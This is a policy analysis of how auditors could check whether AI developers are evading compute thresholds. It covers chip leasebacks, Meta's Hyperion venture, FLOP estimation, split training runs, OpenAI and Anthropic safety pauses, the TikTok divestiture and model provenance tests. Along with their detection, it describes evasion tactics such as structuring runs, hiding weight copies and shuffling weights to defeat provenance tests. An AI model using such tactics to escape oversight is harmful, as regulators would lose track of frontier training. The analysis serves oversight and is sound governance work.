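Future rules may also limit compute itself. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that developers in democratic countries could agree to limit the compute they use for training, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei wrote in a later essay that a law could cap the compute companies devote to making models more capable, although he would rather block models that reach certain capabilities without adequate safeguards. To enforce such a cap, a regulator would need to know how much compute Harrow can still use, whoever owns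 the chips.

### Owning chips, holding a right to them and using them

A company owns chips if it can sell them and loses money when they become obsolete. It has a right to use chips if a contract lets it run jobs on them, whoever owns them. It uses chips when its jobs are running on them. Suppose Harrow had 20,000 chips before the transfer.

| | Before the transfer | After the transfer to Tarn | If Tarn also rents half the chips to others |
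|---|---|---|---|
| Chips Harrow owns | 20,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Chips Harrow has a right to use | 20,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Chips Harrow's jobs occupy on an average day | 17,000 | 17,000 | 9,000 |

Sean (2026), in *Sale-Leaseback, Explained*, defines a sale and leaseback as selling an asset and renting it straight back, and describes how the largest cloud companies use such deals for AI data centres and chips. A deal like this changes only the first row of the table. Harrow receives cash and Tarn takes the risk that the chips lose value, but the same jobs can run on the same machines that night. (Tarn may also gain some influence over Harrow by becoming its main supplier.)

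The other rows can change without a sale. If Harrow kept its 20,000 chips and switched half off, its use would fall, but it could switch them back on at any time. It could also pay for reserved capacity and leave it idle. An auditor should therefore report the three numbers separately, and should count compute as given up only when Harrow's right to use it has ended.

The contract with Tarn shows how much of that right remains. The auditor should check how long the contract runs, who can renew it, whether Harrow's jobs go ahead of other customers', whether Tarn may rent the chips to anyone else, and whether Harrow can buy them back. The auditor should also compare the minimum payment with the amount of compute Harrow says it needs. If Harrow tells a regulator that it needs only 10,000 chips but has promised to pay for 20,000, it should explain what the other 10,000 are for.

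A right to use compute can be worth billions of dollars a year. Under its agreement with SpaceX, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, for capacity in two data-centre clusters until May 2029, according to capefearadvisors, which cites SpaceX's prospectus.

### Meta's Hyperion venture

Meta made a similar arrangement for Hyperion, a data-centre campus it is building in Louisiana. In October 2025 it put land and unfinished construction into a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm. The funds own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%, according to Meta (2025). Each side pays its share of about $27 billion in development costs. The funds contributed about $7 billion in cash at the start, and the venture paid Meta about $3 billion.

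Meta will rent the whole campus once it is built. The leases last four years, with options to extend. Perera (2026), in *THE CLOCKS ON ONE BUILDING*, reports that they start in 2029 and can run for up to 20 years in total. The $27 billion pays for buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network equipment. Meta's announcement does not mention chips, so the venture changes who owns the campus but may not change who owns the chips that will run there. By July 2026 Meta had raised its investment in the campus to more than $50 billion, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Meta boosts investment in Hyperion data center campus to $50B+*.

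A short lease would normally leave the owners with a large risk, because few other tenants could fill a campus of this size. Meta reduced that risk with a residual value guarantee, which covers the first 16 years of operations. If Meta leaves and the campus is worth less than an agreed figure, Meta pays the difference, subject to a cap and other conditions. Perera puts the agreed figure at about $28 billion, declining over time. If it had fallen to $24 billion when Meta left and the campus was worth $18 billion, Meta would owe up to $6 billion.

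#### Who directs the venture and who bears its gains and losses

American accounting rules require a company to include a vehicle like this on its own balance sheet if the company has the power to direct the activities that most affect the vehicle's economic performance and also bears gains or losses that could be significant. If either condition fails, the vehicle's assets and debts stay off the company's balance sheet.

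Meta's 20% stake and its guarantee expose it to losses, so whether the venture belongs on its balance sheet depends mainly on whether Meta has the power to direct the venture's most important activities. According to Perera, Meta identifies these in its quarterly report as remarketing the campus, negotiating with future tenants and selling individual properties. Meta says it lacks the power to direct them, so it leaves the venture off its balance sheet.

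There is a case for the opposite conclusion. TecnoAndroid's *Hyperion*, which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal, points out that Meta has a central role in operating the project and bears risks from delays, design changes and unplanned construction costs. If building and running the campus are the activities that matter most, Meta directs much of what matters. (TecnoAndroid also describes the guarantee as covering the bonds' full residual value, whereas Meta describes a capped payment. An auditor would need the contract to see how much protection the bondholders have.)

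Meta's position is defensible as long as its departure is a real possibility. While Meta remains the tenant, the lease largely determines the venture's income, and the owners' biggest uncertainty is what the campus will be worth afterwards. If everyone expected Meta to stay for 20 years, decisions about the next tenant would affect the venture's results much less. Meta's auditor, EY, listed the treatment as a key audit matter, according to GMT8 Press' *Meta spun off a $27 billion data center project* (2026). Auditors use that label for especially difficult judgements, and it does not mean EY found an error.

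Hyperion is a financing arrangement in which outside investors provide most of the money and Meta gets the use of the buildings. Meta's revenue is hundreds of times the $500 million threshold in the state AI laws, so the venture would not take it out of any of them. Meta announced the terms publicly and repeated the structure in July 2026, when it agreed to build a $14 billion campus in El Paso with funds managed by BlackRock, again keeping 20%.

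An auditor can learn very little about compute use from the accounting result. Meta does not consolidate the Hyperion venture but will still occupy the entire campus. So if Harrow's accounts no longer show any chips, the auditor cannot conclude that Harrow has less compute.

The test can still expose a weak claim. Suppose Tarn is a new company whose only business is holding Harrow's former chips. Harrow decides when to replace the chips and who else may rent them, and it has guaranteed their resale value. Because Harrow makes the most important decisions about Tarn's business and bears a large part of the losses, the chips probably belong on Harrow's balance sheet. If Harrow has left them off, the auditor should ask for the memorandum in which its accountants explained why.

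### Estimating how much compute a training run used

An auditor can estimate training compute from the hardware or from the model. The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

*number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × time*

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the training run achieves. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Nvidia's H100 has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so 20,000 of them at 40% utilisation perform about 7.9 × 10^18 FLOP per second. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the run uses about 6.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is almost seven times the European threshold and about two-thirds of the American one.

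Utilisation is the hardest number for outsiders to check. At 30% the same run would use 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and at 50% it would use 8.5 × 10^25. Using the wrong peak speed can cause a larger error. Nvidia also advertises a second peak speed for the H100, twice as high, but the chip reaches it only when half the numbers in a calculation are zeros in a particular pattern. An auditor who used that figure would get 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP and wrongly conclude that the developer had crossed the American threshold.

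The other method starts from the model. It applies to dense models, which use all their parameters, or weights, on every token, a token being a short piece of text:

*6 × parameters × training tokens*

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) uses the same factor of six for one forward and backward pass. For each token, the forward pass takes two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four more. A model with 500 billion parameters and 22.8 trillion training tokens would need about 6.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the hardware estimate above.

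Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only some of the model's parameters. The formula should include only those parameters. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 100 billion for each token, counting all of them would make the estimate ten times too high.

Both calculations are worth doing, because a difference between them can reveal unreported work. Suppose Harrow says it trained the 500-billion-parameter model in 100 days, but Tarn's records show that Harrow's training cluster was equally busy for 160 days. The other 60 days may have gone to failed runs and experiments, or to a second model that Harrow hasn't mentioned.

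#### What to include in the count

Proposals differ on whether failed runs and experiments count towards a threshold. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that developers count all the compute a project uses, including discarded versions of the model, the creation of training data and the training of any "teacher" model whose outputs the new model learns from. Otherwise, they argue, developers will move work into whatever category the rules leave out. They criticise the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for recommending that developers count only end-to-end training and leave out discarded branches and repeated computations.

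Casper and colleagues' wider count is harder to manipulate, but an auditor has to apply the statute as written. California's definition covers the original training run and later fine-tuning, and a court might well exclude a failed experiment that contributed nothing to the final model. The auditor can report both the narrow and wide totals, and the choice between them matters only if they fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

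Casper and colleagues would let a developer exclude two things when counting compute: the compute behind open models and datasets it obtained free from others, and compute spent on work that only reduces risks to society without making the model more capable. The exclusion for open models would let a developer stage a reduction by publishing a half-trained model and then continuing to train it as though it came from someone else. They suggest that regulators could close this gap by still counting the compute behind anything the same developer released in, for example, the six months before the project began. They also treat companies in a formal partnership as a single developer.

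No estimate will be exact, and the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 reportedly ask developers for accuracy within 30%, a figure that an auditor should check against the current text. An error of that size would put the example between 4.8 × 10^25 and 8.9 × 10^25 FLOP, still above the European threshold and below the American one. But an estimate of 8.5 × 10^25 could mean as much as 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the American threshold, so the auditor would need better data before deciding anything under American law. Casper and colleagues propose that developers submit an itemised report justifying each estimate and exclusion, which would show the auditor which number to check first.

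### Evidence, from easiest to hardest to falsify

| Evidence | What it shows | How someone could falsify it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices and leases | What a company bought, sold or rented, and on what terms | A friendly buyer or landlord signs a backdated contract, or leaves a term out | Whether anyone used the chips, and any unwritten promise of priority |
| Provider logs | Which account ran each job, when, and on how many chips | Whoever runs the servers edits or deletes entries | Who is behind an account, what the job computed, and jobs on other providers' chips |
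| Chip inventories | How many chips a company has, with serial numbers and locations | The company omits a site or moves chips before the count | Chips that it rents elsewhere, and how much it uses any of them |
| Power records | How much electricity a site drew, and when | The utility helps, or the site generates its own power and controls the meter | Whose jobs used the power, and whether the chips were training a model or serving customers |
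| Site inspection | That the chips are present, connected and running | The company keeps a second site secret, or stages the visit | Whatever happens before and after the visit |
| Hardware attestation | What a chip ran, in a record that the chip itself signs cryptographically | Someone extracts the signing key or defeats the chip's security | Chips without this feature, and who benefits from the work |

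This order assumes that the auditor gets each record from the organisation that normally keeps it. If Harrow copies Tarn's logs into a spreadsheet, the spreadsheet is weaker evidence than a lease the auditor obtained from Tarn's bank. The auditor should therefore ask Tarn for the logs, the chip supplier for the invoices and the utility for the meter readings.

Cloud providers already collect much of what an auditor needs. Seferis and Fist, who build on earlier work by Heim and colleagues, note that providers record the hardware a customer requests, how long the customer uses it, the traffic between machines and the energy they consume. Providers do not collect customers' code or training data, because doing so would violate customers' privacy. Hardware attestation could one day confirm facts about the code and data without revealing them. Heim and colleagues estimated that chipmakers would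 need two to four years to build it into their products, so for now auditors will usually have to work without it.

Power records are useful mainly for disproving claims. Suppose Harrow's site has 20,000 chips, and each draws 1.4 kilowatts when busy, including its share of the power for servers and cooling. The site then draws 28 megawatts at full load. If Harrow says it has switched off half the chips and the site still draws 27 megawatts, Harrow is wrong. But if Harrow says Tarn now rents half the chips to other customers, the site should draw about the same power whether or not that is true. An auditor might be able to check that claim against Tarn's logs and its other customers' invoices.

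A company can easily leave chips idle when an inspector visits for a single day. Logs and meter readings that cover several months are harder to fake, and inspectors can use them to check whether the day they visited was normal.

### Training that a developer splits into smaller jobs

A developer could try to hide a large training run by dividing it into jobs that each look too small to matter. Seferis and Fist call this compute structuring, by analogy with splitting a large bank transfer to avoid reporting rules. The developer could run the jobs one after another, each continuing from the partly trained weights of the last, or run them at the same time under different accounts and combine the results at intervals. It could also disguise training as something else, such as weather forecasting or serving a finished model to customers.

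The proposed method starts by classifying each job. The provider records who the customer is, what the customer says the job is for, the total number of operations, the number of operations per second and the speed of data transfer between machines. If the customer declares a training job, the provider classifies it as training. Otherwise the provider compares the three measurements with predetermined limits. A job above all three limits counts as training, a job above one or two counts as potentially training, and a job below all three counts as not training.

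The limit on the number of operations has to be far below the legal threshold, or a developer could avoid it by splitting a training run into small pieces. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24. Disguising a training run doesn't help much, because the developer can add fake activity but can't remove the operations and data transfers that training needs.

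The provider then adds up the compute used by each customer's suspicious jobs over every possible period. It totals jobs that ran one after another, jobs that ran in parallel and exchanged more than a set amount of data, and both types together. The method flags the customer for inspection if any total exceeds the legal threshold, or if the combined jobs run fast enough to train a frontier model within about three years.

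Suppose Harrow plans a new run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and divides it into four consecutive jobs of 3 × 10^25. On 20,000 chips, each job takes about 44 days. Each job is below the 10^26 threshold but well above 10^24, so the provider includes all four in the total, which exceeds the threshold.

The method assumes that fewer than ten cloud providers can host frontier training, that they verify their customers' identities, and that they share information about large jobs with one another or with a regulator. The last assumption is the weakest, because such sharing exists only in part, as Seferis and Fist acknowledge. It is also essential, because Anthropic, for example, buys compute from Amazon, Google and SpaceX, and none of the three could calculate Anthropic's total from its own logs. The method also assumes that a developer won't spend more than about 18 months on a training run, since a longer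 run would produce an outdated model.

False alarms would be common. A run of 10^26 FLOP spread over three years needs about 10^18 operations a second. About 2,700 of the chips in the earlier example could supply that at 40% utilisation, and many companies use that number to serve customers. Seferis and Fist accept this because they would rather inspect a harmless job than miss a dangerous one, and because few companies can afford frontier training. Inspectors would still need a quick way to clear the same harmless services each time the method flags them.

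Seferis and Fist admit that the method could fail if parallel jobs exchanged too little data for a provider to notice. Such jobs normally exchange so much that a provider can't overlook it, but researchers have trained small models on separate clusters with about 500 times less communication. That reduction might still not hide a frontier run. A model with 500 billion parameters takes up about a terabyte at two bytes per parameter, so if its clusters synchronised 200 times, each would send about 200 terabytes in a regular pattern. But if developers learn to train the parts of a model almost independently and combine them at the end, there may be too little traffic to detect. The experiments so far used models of up to a billion parameters and only four servers with eight chips each, so nobody knows whether the technique would work for the largest models.

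The paper analyses the method, but nobody has yet tried it on real frontier training. The paper also notes that public datasets of cloud jobs do not represent such training, so even the classification step needs more research. The limits would also need regular revision, because algorithms improve about threefold each year, according to estimates the paper cites. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today might take a third of that next year.

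For staged reductions, the most important weakness is that the method runs separately for each customer. Suppose Harrow runs the first two jobs from the earlier example and the medical company, now a separate business with its own account, runs the last two. Each customer's total is 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The speed test might still flag both accounts, but an inspector who examined either one alone would find a run below the threshold. The inspector would need to ask where the medical company's starting weights came from, or already know from the ownership inquiry that Calder holds 30% of both companies. (Whether the law then lets a regulator add the two runs together is a separate question.)

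The regulator should therefore give providers a list of companies whose accounts they should examine together. Seferis and Fist suggest that providers could protect customers' privacy by reporting identifiers instead of names. Someone would then have to hold the key that matches identifiers to legal names, or ownership records could not be used to work out which accounts to examine together.

Harrow's transfer to Tarn gives the auditor better evidence, as long as Tarn is independent of Harrow. The logs now come from Tarn, whereas Harrow kept its own logs while it ran its own chips and could have altered them.

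### The safety statements of OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

The same records could also confirm statements unrelated to leaving a law's scope. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused one type of training for two weeks and that its largest planned training run was on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. That autumn it reportedly moved 5 to 10% of its compute to safety work. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

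Neither company was trying to get below a legal threshold, since moving chips between teams doesn't reduce a company's revenue and delaying a run from November to January doesn't reduce the number of operations it uses. But the public has no direct way to check the companies' statements. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down.

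#### OpenAI's share of compute for safety

A pledge of a percentage of compute means little unless it states the total and the period the percentage applies to. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of its compute over four years to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems. According to Quartz's *OpenAI didn't keep promises made to its AI safety team, report says*, one person familiar with the team said that OpenAI never made clear whether this meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. The team reportedly never came close to receiving 20%. Fortune (2024) reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's vice president of research told the team that the company was declining the team's requests for more chips.

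The definition of safety work matters as much as the base. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* is about systems that monitor OpenAI's models for dangerous behaviour. If OpenAI counts this monitoring as safety work, its safety share could rise by several percentage points even if safety researchers get no more chips. Monitoring may be an excellent use of compute, but readers told that compute has moved to safety may think it went to safety researchers.

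A larger share for safety also doesn't mean less compute for everything else. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and uses 2 for safety. A year later it has 200 units and uses 20 of them (10%) for safety. It has kept its promise, and the compute for other work has grown from 98 units to 180.

To confirm OpenAI's statement, an auditor would need the logs of its scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips. These should show how many chip-hours each team used, both as totals and as shares, for several months before and after the change. The auditor would also need OpenAI's written definition of safety work and a random sample of the jobs it classified that way. Records of refused requests for compute are needed too, because such refusals were the clearest sign in 2024 that the promised resources had not arrived.

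#### Anthropic's delayed training run

Amodei said that no specific incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would use it to strengthen its security and its models' alignment, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If the company isn't satisfied with its progress by January, it will wait longer. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers have already moved from capability work to safety and security teams, but that smaller-scale research continues and will make up for some of the lost time.

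Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training begins. It also finds some evidence that the delay is real, because Anthropic had already told investors in its S-1 of 26 October that it had recently chosen to delay a training run by more than a month, and a false statement in such a document carries legal risk. This is better evidence of a delay than of the exact dates.

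The original date is harder to verify than the new one, because a company could announce a delay to a schedule it had never expected to meet. An auditor should look for the training plan, chip reservations and budget that Anthropic's managers approved before October. If those documents show, for example, that 20,000 chips were set aside for the run from mid-November, the company did postpone a planned run. If they show that the chips or the data would not have been ready until January anyway, safety wasn't the only reason for the new date.

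The scheduler's logs and the sites' power records would show when the run actually starts and what the reserved chips did in the meantime. If the chips stayed idle, served customers or ran security tests, that would be consistent with the announcement. A series of medium-sized training jobs would need a closer look, because Anthropic could have begun training the new model in pieces. The auditor could add those jobs together, as Seferis and Fist propose, and check whether the January run starts from weights that one of those jobs produced.

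Outside evaluators working inside the companies are the most likely to see such records. Amodei has compared them to the supervisors who work inside large banks, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have promised them access similar to an employee's. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that the companies are doing useful things but have given less access than they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Confirming a start date would expose few trade secrets, because an evaluator needs only the time, size and owner of each job, not the code or data.

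## Checking whether a model has really passed to someone else

Unlike a company that sells its chips, a company that sells a model can hand over every file and still have a full copy, because copying the weights leaves the originals in place. Even a terabyte of weights fits on a portable drive.

Suppose Harrow sells its model to a company called Wexley in 2029. Harrow would say it no longer has a model whose safety incidents it must report, and Wexley would say the law doesn't cover a company that has trained nothing. If Harrow secretly kept running the model, neither company would admit that it had to report anything.

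### The parts of a model

A seller can part with some of the following and keep the rest.

| Part | What Wexley needs it for | What Harrow could keep |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Running the model at all | A copy, or access to Wexley's copy |
| Training code and data | Training a successor, or finding out why the model behaves badly | Both, which leaves Wexley with a finished model that it can only adjust |
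| Right to modify | Adding safeguards, fine-tuning for new tasks | A veto over changes, or ownership of Wexley's improvements |
| Right to deploy | Offering the model to customers | Whole markets, such as every customer in health care |
| Revenue | Paying for chips and staff | A fee for each use |
| Staff | Running the system and repairing it | The engineers who understand it |

Harrow could also license any of these instead of selling it. A licence is permission to use something that the licensor still owns, and it can carry conditions and an end date. Licensing models is ordinary business and misleads nobody if everyone calls it licensing. A deal is misleading when the parties call it a sale or a divestiture but the seller has kept the parts that matter most. Critics say this happened with TikTok, the fullest precedent for divesting an algorithm.

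### How ByteDance divided TikTok's American business

ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, built the app's recommendation algorithm, a machine-learning system that chooses which videos each user sees. In April 2024 Congress passed a law that barred app stores and hosting companies from carrying TikTok in the United States unless ByteDance completed a "qualified divestiture". The president decides whether a deal qualifies. The deal must end a foreign adversary's control of the app and rule out any "operational relationship" between the American business and its former affiliates. That includes any agreement to share data and "any cooperation with respect to the operation of a content recommendation algorithm", as the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel quotes the law in *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026).

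The deal closed on 22 January 2026. ByteDance kept 19.9% of a new joint venture, and Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX took 15% each. According to an internal memo described in *TikTok agrees U.S. joint venture deal with Oracle, Silver Lake and MGX* (Ortutay, 2025), affiliates of existing ByteDance investors would hold another 30.1%, which would bring their combined share with ByteDance to exactly half. Some of the affiliates are American firms, and nothing suggests that ByteDance controls them. But an investor with money in both companies has less reason than an unrelated party to bargain hard over what one pays the other.

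TikTok's US joint venture stores American users' data in Oracle's cloud, decides what content to remove, and retrains the algorithm on American data, according to Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*. Oracle is the venture's security partner and helps review the source code. ByteDance's own American companies keep advertising, e-commerce and marketing, and manage the connection to the global app. ByteDance also keeps the intellectual property in the algorithm and licenses it to the venture for a fee, according to a December memo from TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, that Trivium China (2026) describes. Chew sits on the venture's seven-member board.

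The money mostly goes to ByteDance first. Korea JoongAng Daily's *TikTok seals deal for new U.S. joint venture to avoid ban* (2026) cites Reuters' sources as saying that the venture would receive a portion of revenue in return for its technology and data services. Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* put the value of the American business at about $14 billion, roughly what analysts think it earns from advertising in one year. That price puzzled many people, but it may be low partly because the buyers didn't get the most profitable part. A company that gets a share of revenue for looking after data is worth much less than one that owns the advertising. Opponents of the deal see the price as a favour to the president's friends. An auditor who finds a model sold at a suspiciously low price should check which parts the buyer paid for before concluding that the price was unfair.

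### The arguments over whether the deal qualifies

The government's case begins with the executive order *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security*, in which Trump (2025) determined on 25 September 2025 that the planned deal would be a qualified divestiture. ByteDance would own less than 20% of the venture, which would control the algorithm's operation, the code and content moderation. American security partners would monitor software updates and data flows, and every recommendation model that used American data would need retraining. CBS News' *TikTok finalizes deal to form new U.S. entity to avoid ban* points out that Congress had left the decision to the president, which gives this determination considerable weight.

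However, it came four months before the deal closed and assessed a framework agreement. A regulator who approves a framework agreement should review the deal again when the parties sign the contracts.

Keeping a foreign stake below 20% also proves less than the government suggests. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* gives three alternative tests for whether a foreign adversary controls a company. One is a stake of at least 20%, and another is whether the company is subject to a foreign owner's "direction or control", so holding 19.9% avoids only the test based on the size of the stake.

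An older law bans TikTok from government devices if ByteDance, or an entity "owned" by ByteDance, develops or provides it. In a July 2026 opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel read "owned" as meaning a controlling stake and concluded that the ban no longer applied after the deal. *Rescission of M-23-13* (Vought, 2026) then withdrew the guidance that had kept the app off those devices. Masnick, Bode and colleagues respond in *tiktok ban* that ByteDance still owns a large stake and that users still have the same app.

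The opinion is weakest in its reasoning about the algorithm. The office argued that it would be inaccurate to attribute the app's current code to ByteDance because the venture is retraining the algorithm. But retraining changes the numbers a system has learned and can leave all of its code unchanged. The opinion doesn't mention the licence. The office relied for its facts on a letter from the venture's own general counsel, although it acknowledged that different facts could undermine its conclusion.

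Critics concentrate on what ByteDance kept. FDD's *Newly Signed Deal Offers Pathway for Chinese Company ByteDance* (2026) argues that control of the source code may let ByteDance manipulate content, and notes that earlier attempts to audit the code stalled because there was so much of it. Oracle can examine what the algorithm does, but it can't change the algorithm alone or block updates that come from ByteDance's intellectual property, according to Open Terms Archive's *The TikTok saga*. Oracle is also an awkward choice of auditor, since it owns 15% of the venture, has an executive on the board and supplies the cloud. (The venture says that outside experts will certify its security programme too.)

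A lawsuit contains more detailed allegations. Tan, Reid and Doe (2026) allege in *Procedural Motions (1) for Leave to File Amended Petition* that the venture has too few engineers to maintain the app, shares AI models and legal staff with ByteDance, and uses ByteDance's internal software. They also allege that the venture's data scientists develop queries with ByteDance staff, some of them in China, and often send them the results. The general counsel wrote in the letter that ByteDance staff may not "directly" access or retrieve data from the secure system. Both accounts could be true, because someone who can't log in can still receive the results by email. An auditor should therefore check where query results go as well as who can log in.

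Doe is a former ByteDance employee who lost a job in the reorganisation, and the other two own shares in TikTok's competitors, so all three have something to gain. No court has tested their evidence. But anyone can easily check their allegation that Apple's and Google's app stores both listed a ByteDance subsidiary, not the venture, as the app's publisher. Whoever controls the publisher's account can normally send updates to every user's phone.

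Based on the text of the law, the critics have the better argument if ByteDance still supplies code, engineers or updates. The government has a reasonable answer only if the venture received a permanent copy of the algorithm and now develops it alone, and ByteDance only collects a fee. The companies haven't published the licence. Center for American Progress' *The TikTok deal leaves many questions unanswered* also criticises the announcement for giving outsiders too little information to judge compliance.

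The courts have not settled the question either. Tan and Reid sued in the federal appeals court in Washington in March 2026. The government asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that they had sued too late. The law allows 90 days for a challenge, and the government said the September determination was the last decision anyone could challenge. On that view the deadline passed on 24 December 2025, four weeks before the deal closed, so nobody could have waited to see the finished deal before suing. In July the court left the motion to the judges who will hear the full case, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*.

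### Changes, updates and payments

An auditor of Harrow's sale would first check who can change the model. Wexley's code repository records who wrote and approved each change, and its release system lists the accounts that can release a new version to customers. If Harrow's engineers wrote most of the changes after the sale, Harrow is still the model's developer in practice. The auditor can also ask Wexley to make the model refuse a new category of request and release the change without consulting Harrow. If Wexley needs Harrow's consent, Harrow has kept a contractual veto over safety measures.

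If Harrow sends Wexley updates to the model, Wexley depends on Harrow, which is normal for a few months of security patches but much less normal after three years. Updates from Wexley to Harrow give the seller an up-to-date model. A contract may allow this through a grant-back clause, which gives the seller a licence to every improvement the buyer makes. The auditor should look for such a clause and for large file transfers between the companies.

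The auditor should also check who is paid each time someone uses the model. Suppose Wexley buys the model from Harrow and earns $100 million a year from it. If Wexley paid a fixed price, it keeps all of it. If it owes Harrow 70% of sales, Harrow gets $70 million and loses $7 million whenever sales fall by a tenth, much as an owner would. Royalties can be legitimate when nobody knows what a new model will earn, so the auditor should consider the rate, how long it lasts and whether it has a cap. Royalties also count as Harrow's revenue for the $500 million test, whoever owns the model.

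### Whether the buyer could continue alone

These ties matter more if the buyer can't do without them. The auditor should therefore ask what would happen if the licence ended tomorrow and the seller stopped providing support.

In a court filing of May 2024, which Tan, Reid and Doe quote, TikTok said that new engineers would need "years" to learn the source code well enough to maintain it, and that they would need ByteDance's software tools. TikTok was fighting the law at the time and had a strong reason to exaggerate. Even so, the venture took over only 20 months later. It kept some experienced people, including a chief executive and a security chief who had worked at TikTok, but an auditor would want to know how many of the engineers who write the code had moved with them.

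Wexley could show its independence from Harrow in a trial on a separate copy of the model, so that customers don't suffer if something breaks. For 30 days, Wexley would work without Harrow's accounts, software or staff. It would have to load the weights on servers that Harrow doesn't control, serve a realistic number of requests, find and repair a fault planted by the auditor, and fine-tune the model on new data. The hardest task would be to start training a successor with the code and data Wexley bought. A full run could take months, but a few days would show whether the code works and whether anyone at Wexley understands it.

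Wexley might pass every task except the last. It would then control the existing model but still depend on Harrow for the next one, and the auditor should report both facts. A buyer may also fail at first for good reasons. After a corporate split, the seller often provides services for a transitional period. A failure in the first month means little if the contract ends those services after a year and Wexley is hiring. A failure after two years, with the services extended twice, would be strong evidence that Harrow had never given up control.

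The auditor should also check who can terminate the licence, on what grounds, and what the buyer must then hand back. If Harrow can cancel on 30 days' notice and Wexley must then delete the weights, Wexley has strong reason not to displease Harrow, even if its engineers are excellent.

### Copies that the seller keeps

If Harrow says it has deleted its copies, the auditor can check this against the baseline, which should list every copy that existed before the sale and its hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. Identical files have identical hashes, so the auditor can search Harrow's storage for files with the listed hashes and match each deletion record to a listed copy. The search should include backups, Tarn's servers and senior engineers' laptops. The auditor should also check the access logs for anyone opening the weights after the sale, and for unexplained terabyte-sized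 transfers in the weeks before it.

This can show that Harrow deleted the copies it admitted to having, but not that no other copy exists. Changing one number in the file changes the hash, so the search would miss a slightly altered or compressed copy, and a disconnected drive leaves no log. An employee who saw the drive might say so, which is another reason to protect whistleblowers. Running a frontier model for many customers is much harder to hide than storing one, because it takes so many chips.

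Harrow might instead use a hidden copy to build its next model. The auditor would then have to determine whether the new model was derived from the old one.

### Whether one model descends from another

A model's ancestry still matters after an honest sale, because a regulator may have to count the older model's compute towards the newer one's total. Training records are the easiest evidence to obtain. The settings for a training run show whether it began from random numbers or from an existing file of weights, and if so, which file. A regulator can check these records against the amount of compute used. In the earlier example, a model with 500 billion parameters needed 100 days on 20,000 chips. If Harrow produced a new model of the same size and ability after ten days on those chips, it probably started from the weights of a model that had already been trained.

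Developers also save checkpoints, copies of the weights at intervals during training. An auditor can load one, repeat the training with the recorded data and see whether the result closely matches the next checkpoint. It won't match perfectly, because chips round numbers in slightly different ways. If Harrow saved 1,000 checkpoints over a 100-day run, repeating one interval would take 2.4 hours on the original number of chips, so ten would take one day, or 1% of the run. The auditor should focus on the first few intervals rather than choose all ten at random, because a developer that secretly started from old weights needs to forge only the beginning of the record.

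If the records are missing or doubtful, the auditor can compare the models themselves. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for auditors who have both sets of weights. Within each layer of a network, the order of the units is arbitrary, and shuffling them along with their connections leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. A fine-tuned copy keeps its parent's order, which a model trained from a separate random start would match only by chance. The test measures how closely two models match, unit by unit, then repeats the measurement with shuffled versions. If the real pair matches better than almost all the shuffled ones, the models probably share an origin.

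Zhu and colleagues tried this on 210 pairs drawn from 21 open models and correctly identified every related pair. The auditor sets the rate of false alarms. With a cut-off of 1%, about one unrelated pair in 100 would look related by chance. A developer could defeat the test by shuffling a copied model's units before handing it over, so the researchers devised another version that matches units by how they respond to the same inputs. This version withstands shuffling, but its error rate was estimated from experiments and is not mathematically guaranteed.

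An auditor who can only send questions to the models has to accept more errors. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena checked whether two models' answers to the same prompts matched more often than those of unrelated models. In tests on more than 600 models, the method found 80 to 90% of the related pairs, and 90 to 95% of the pairs it flagged were related.

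A smaller share of flags would be correct if an auditor ran such a test on many models that were unlikely to be descendants. Suppose a test catches 85% of descendants and wrongly flags 5% of unrelated models. Among 1,000 models that include 50 descendants, it would flag about 43 of the descendants and 48 of the others, so more than half the flags would be wrong. Such a test is better suited to checking one model that the auditor already has reason to suspect. The largest model in the study had 4 billion parameters, less than a hundredth the size of the model in the example, and the error rates may differ at the larger scale.

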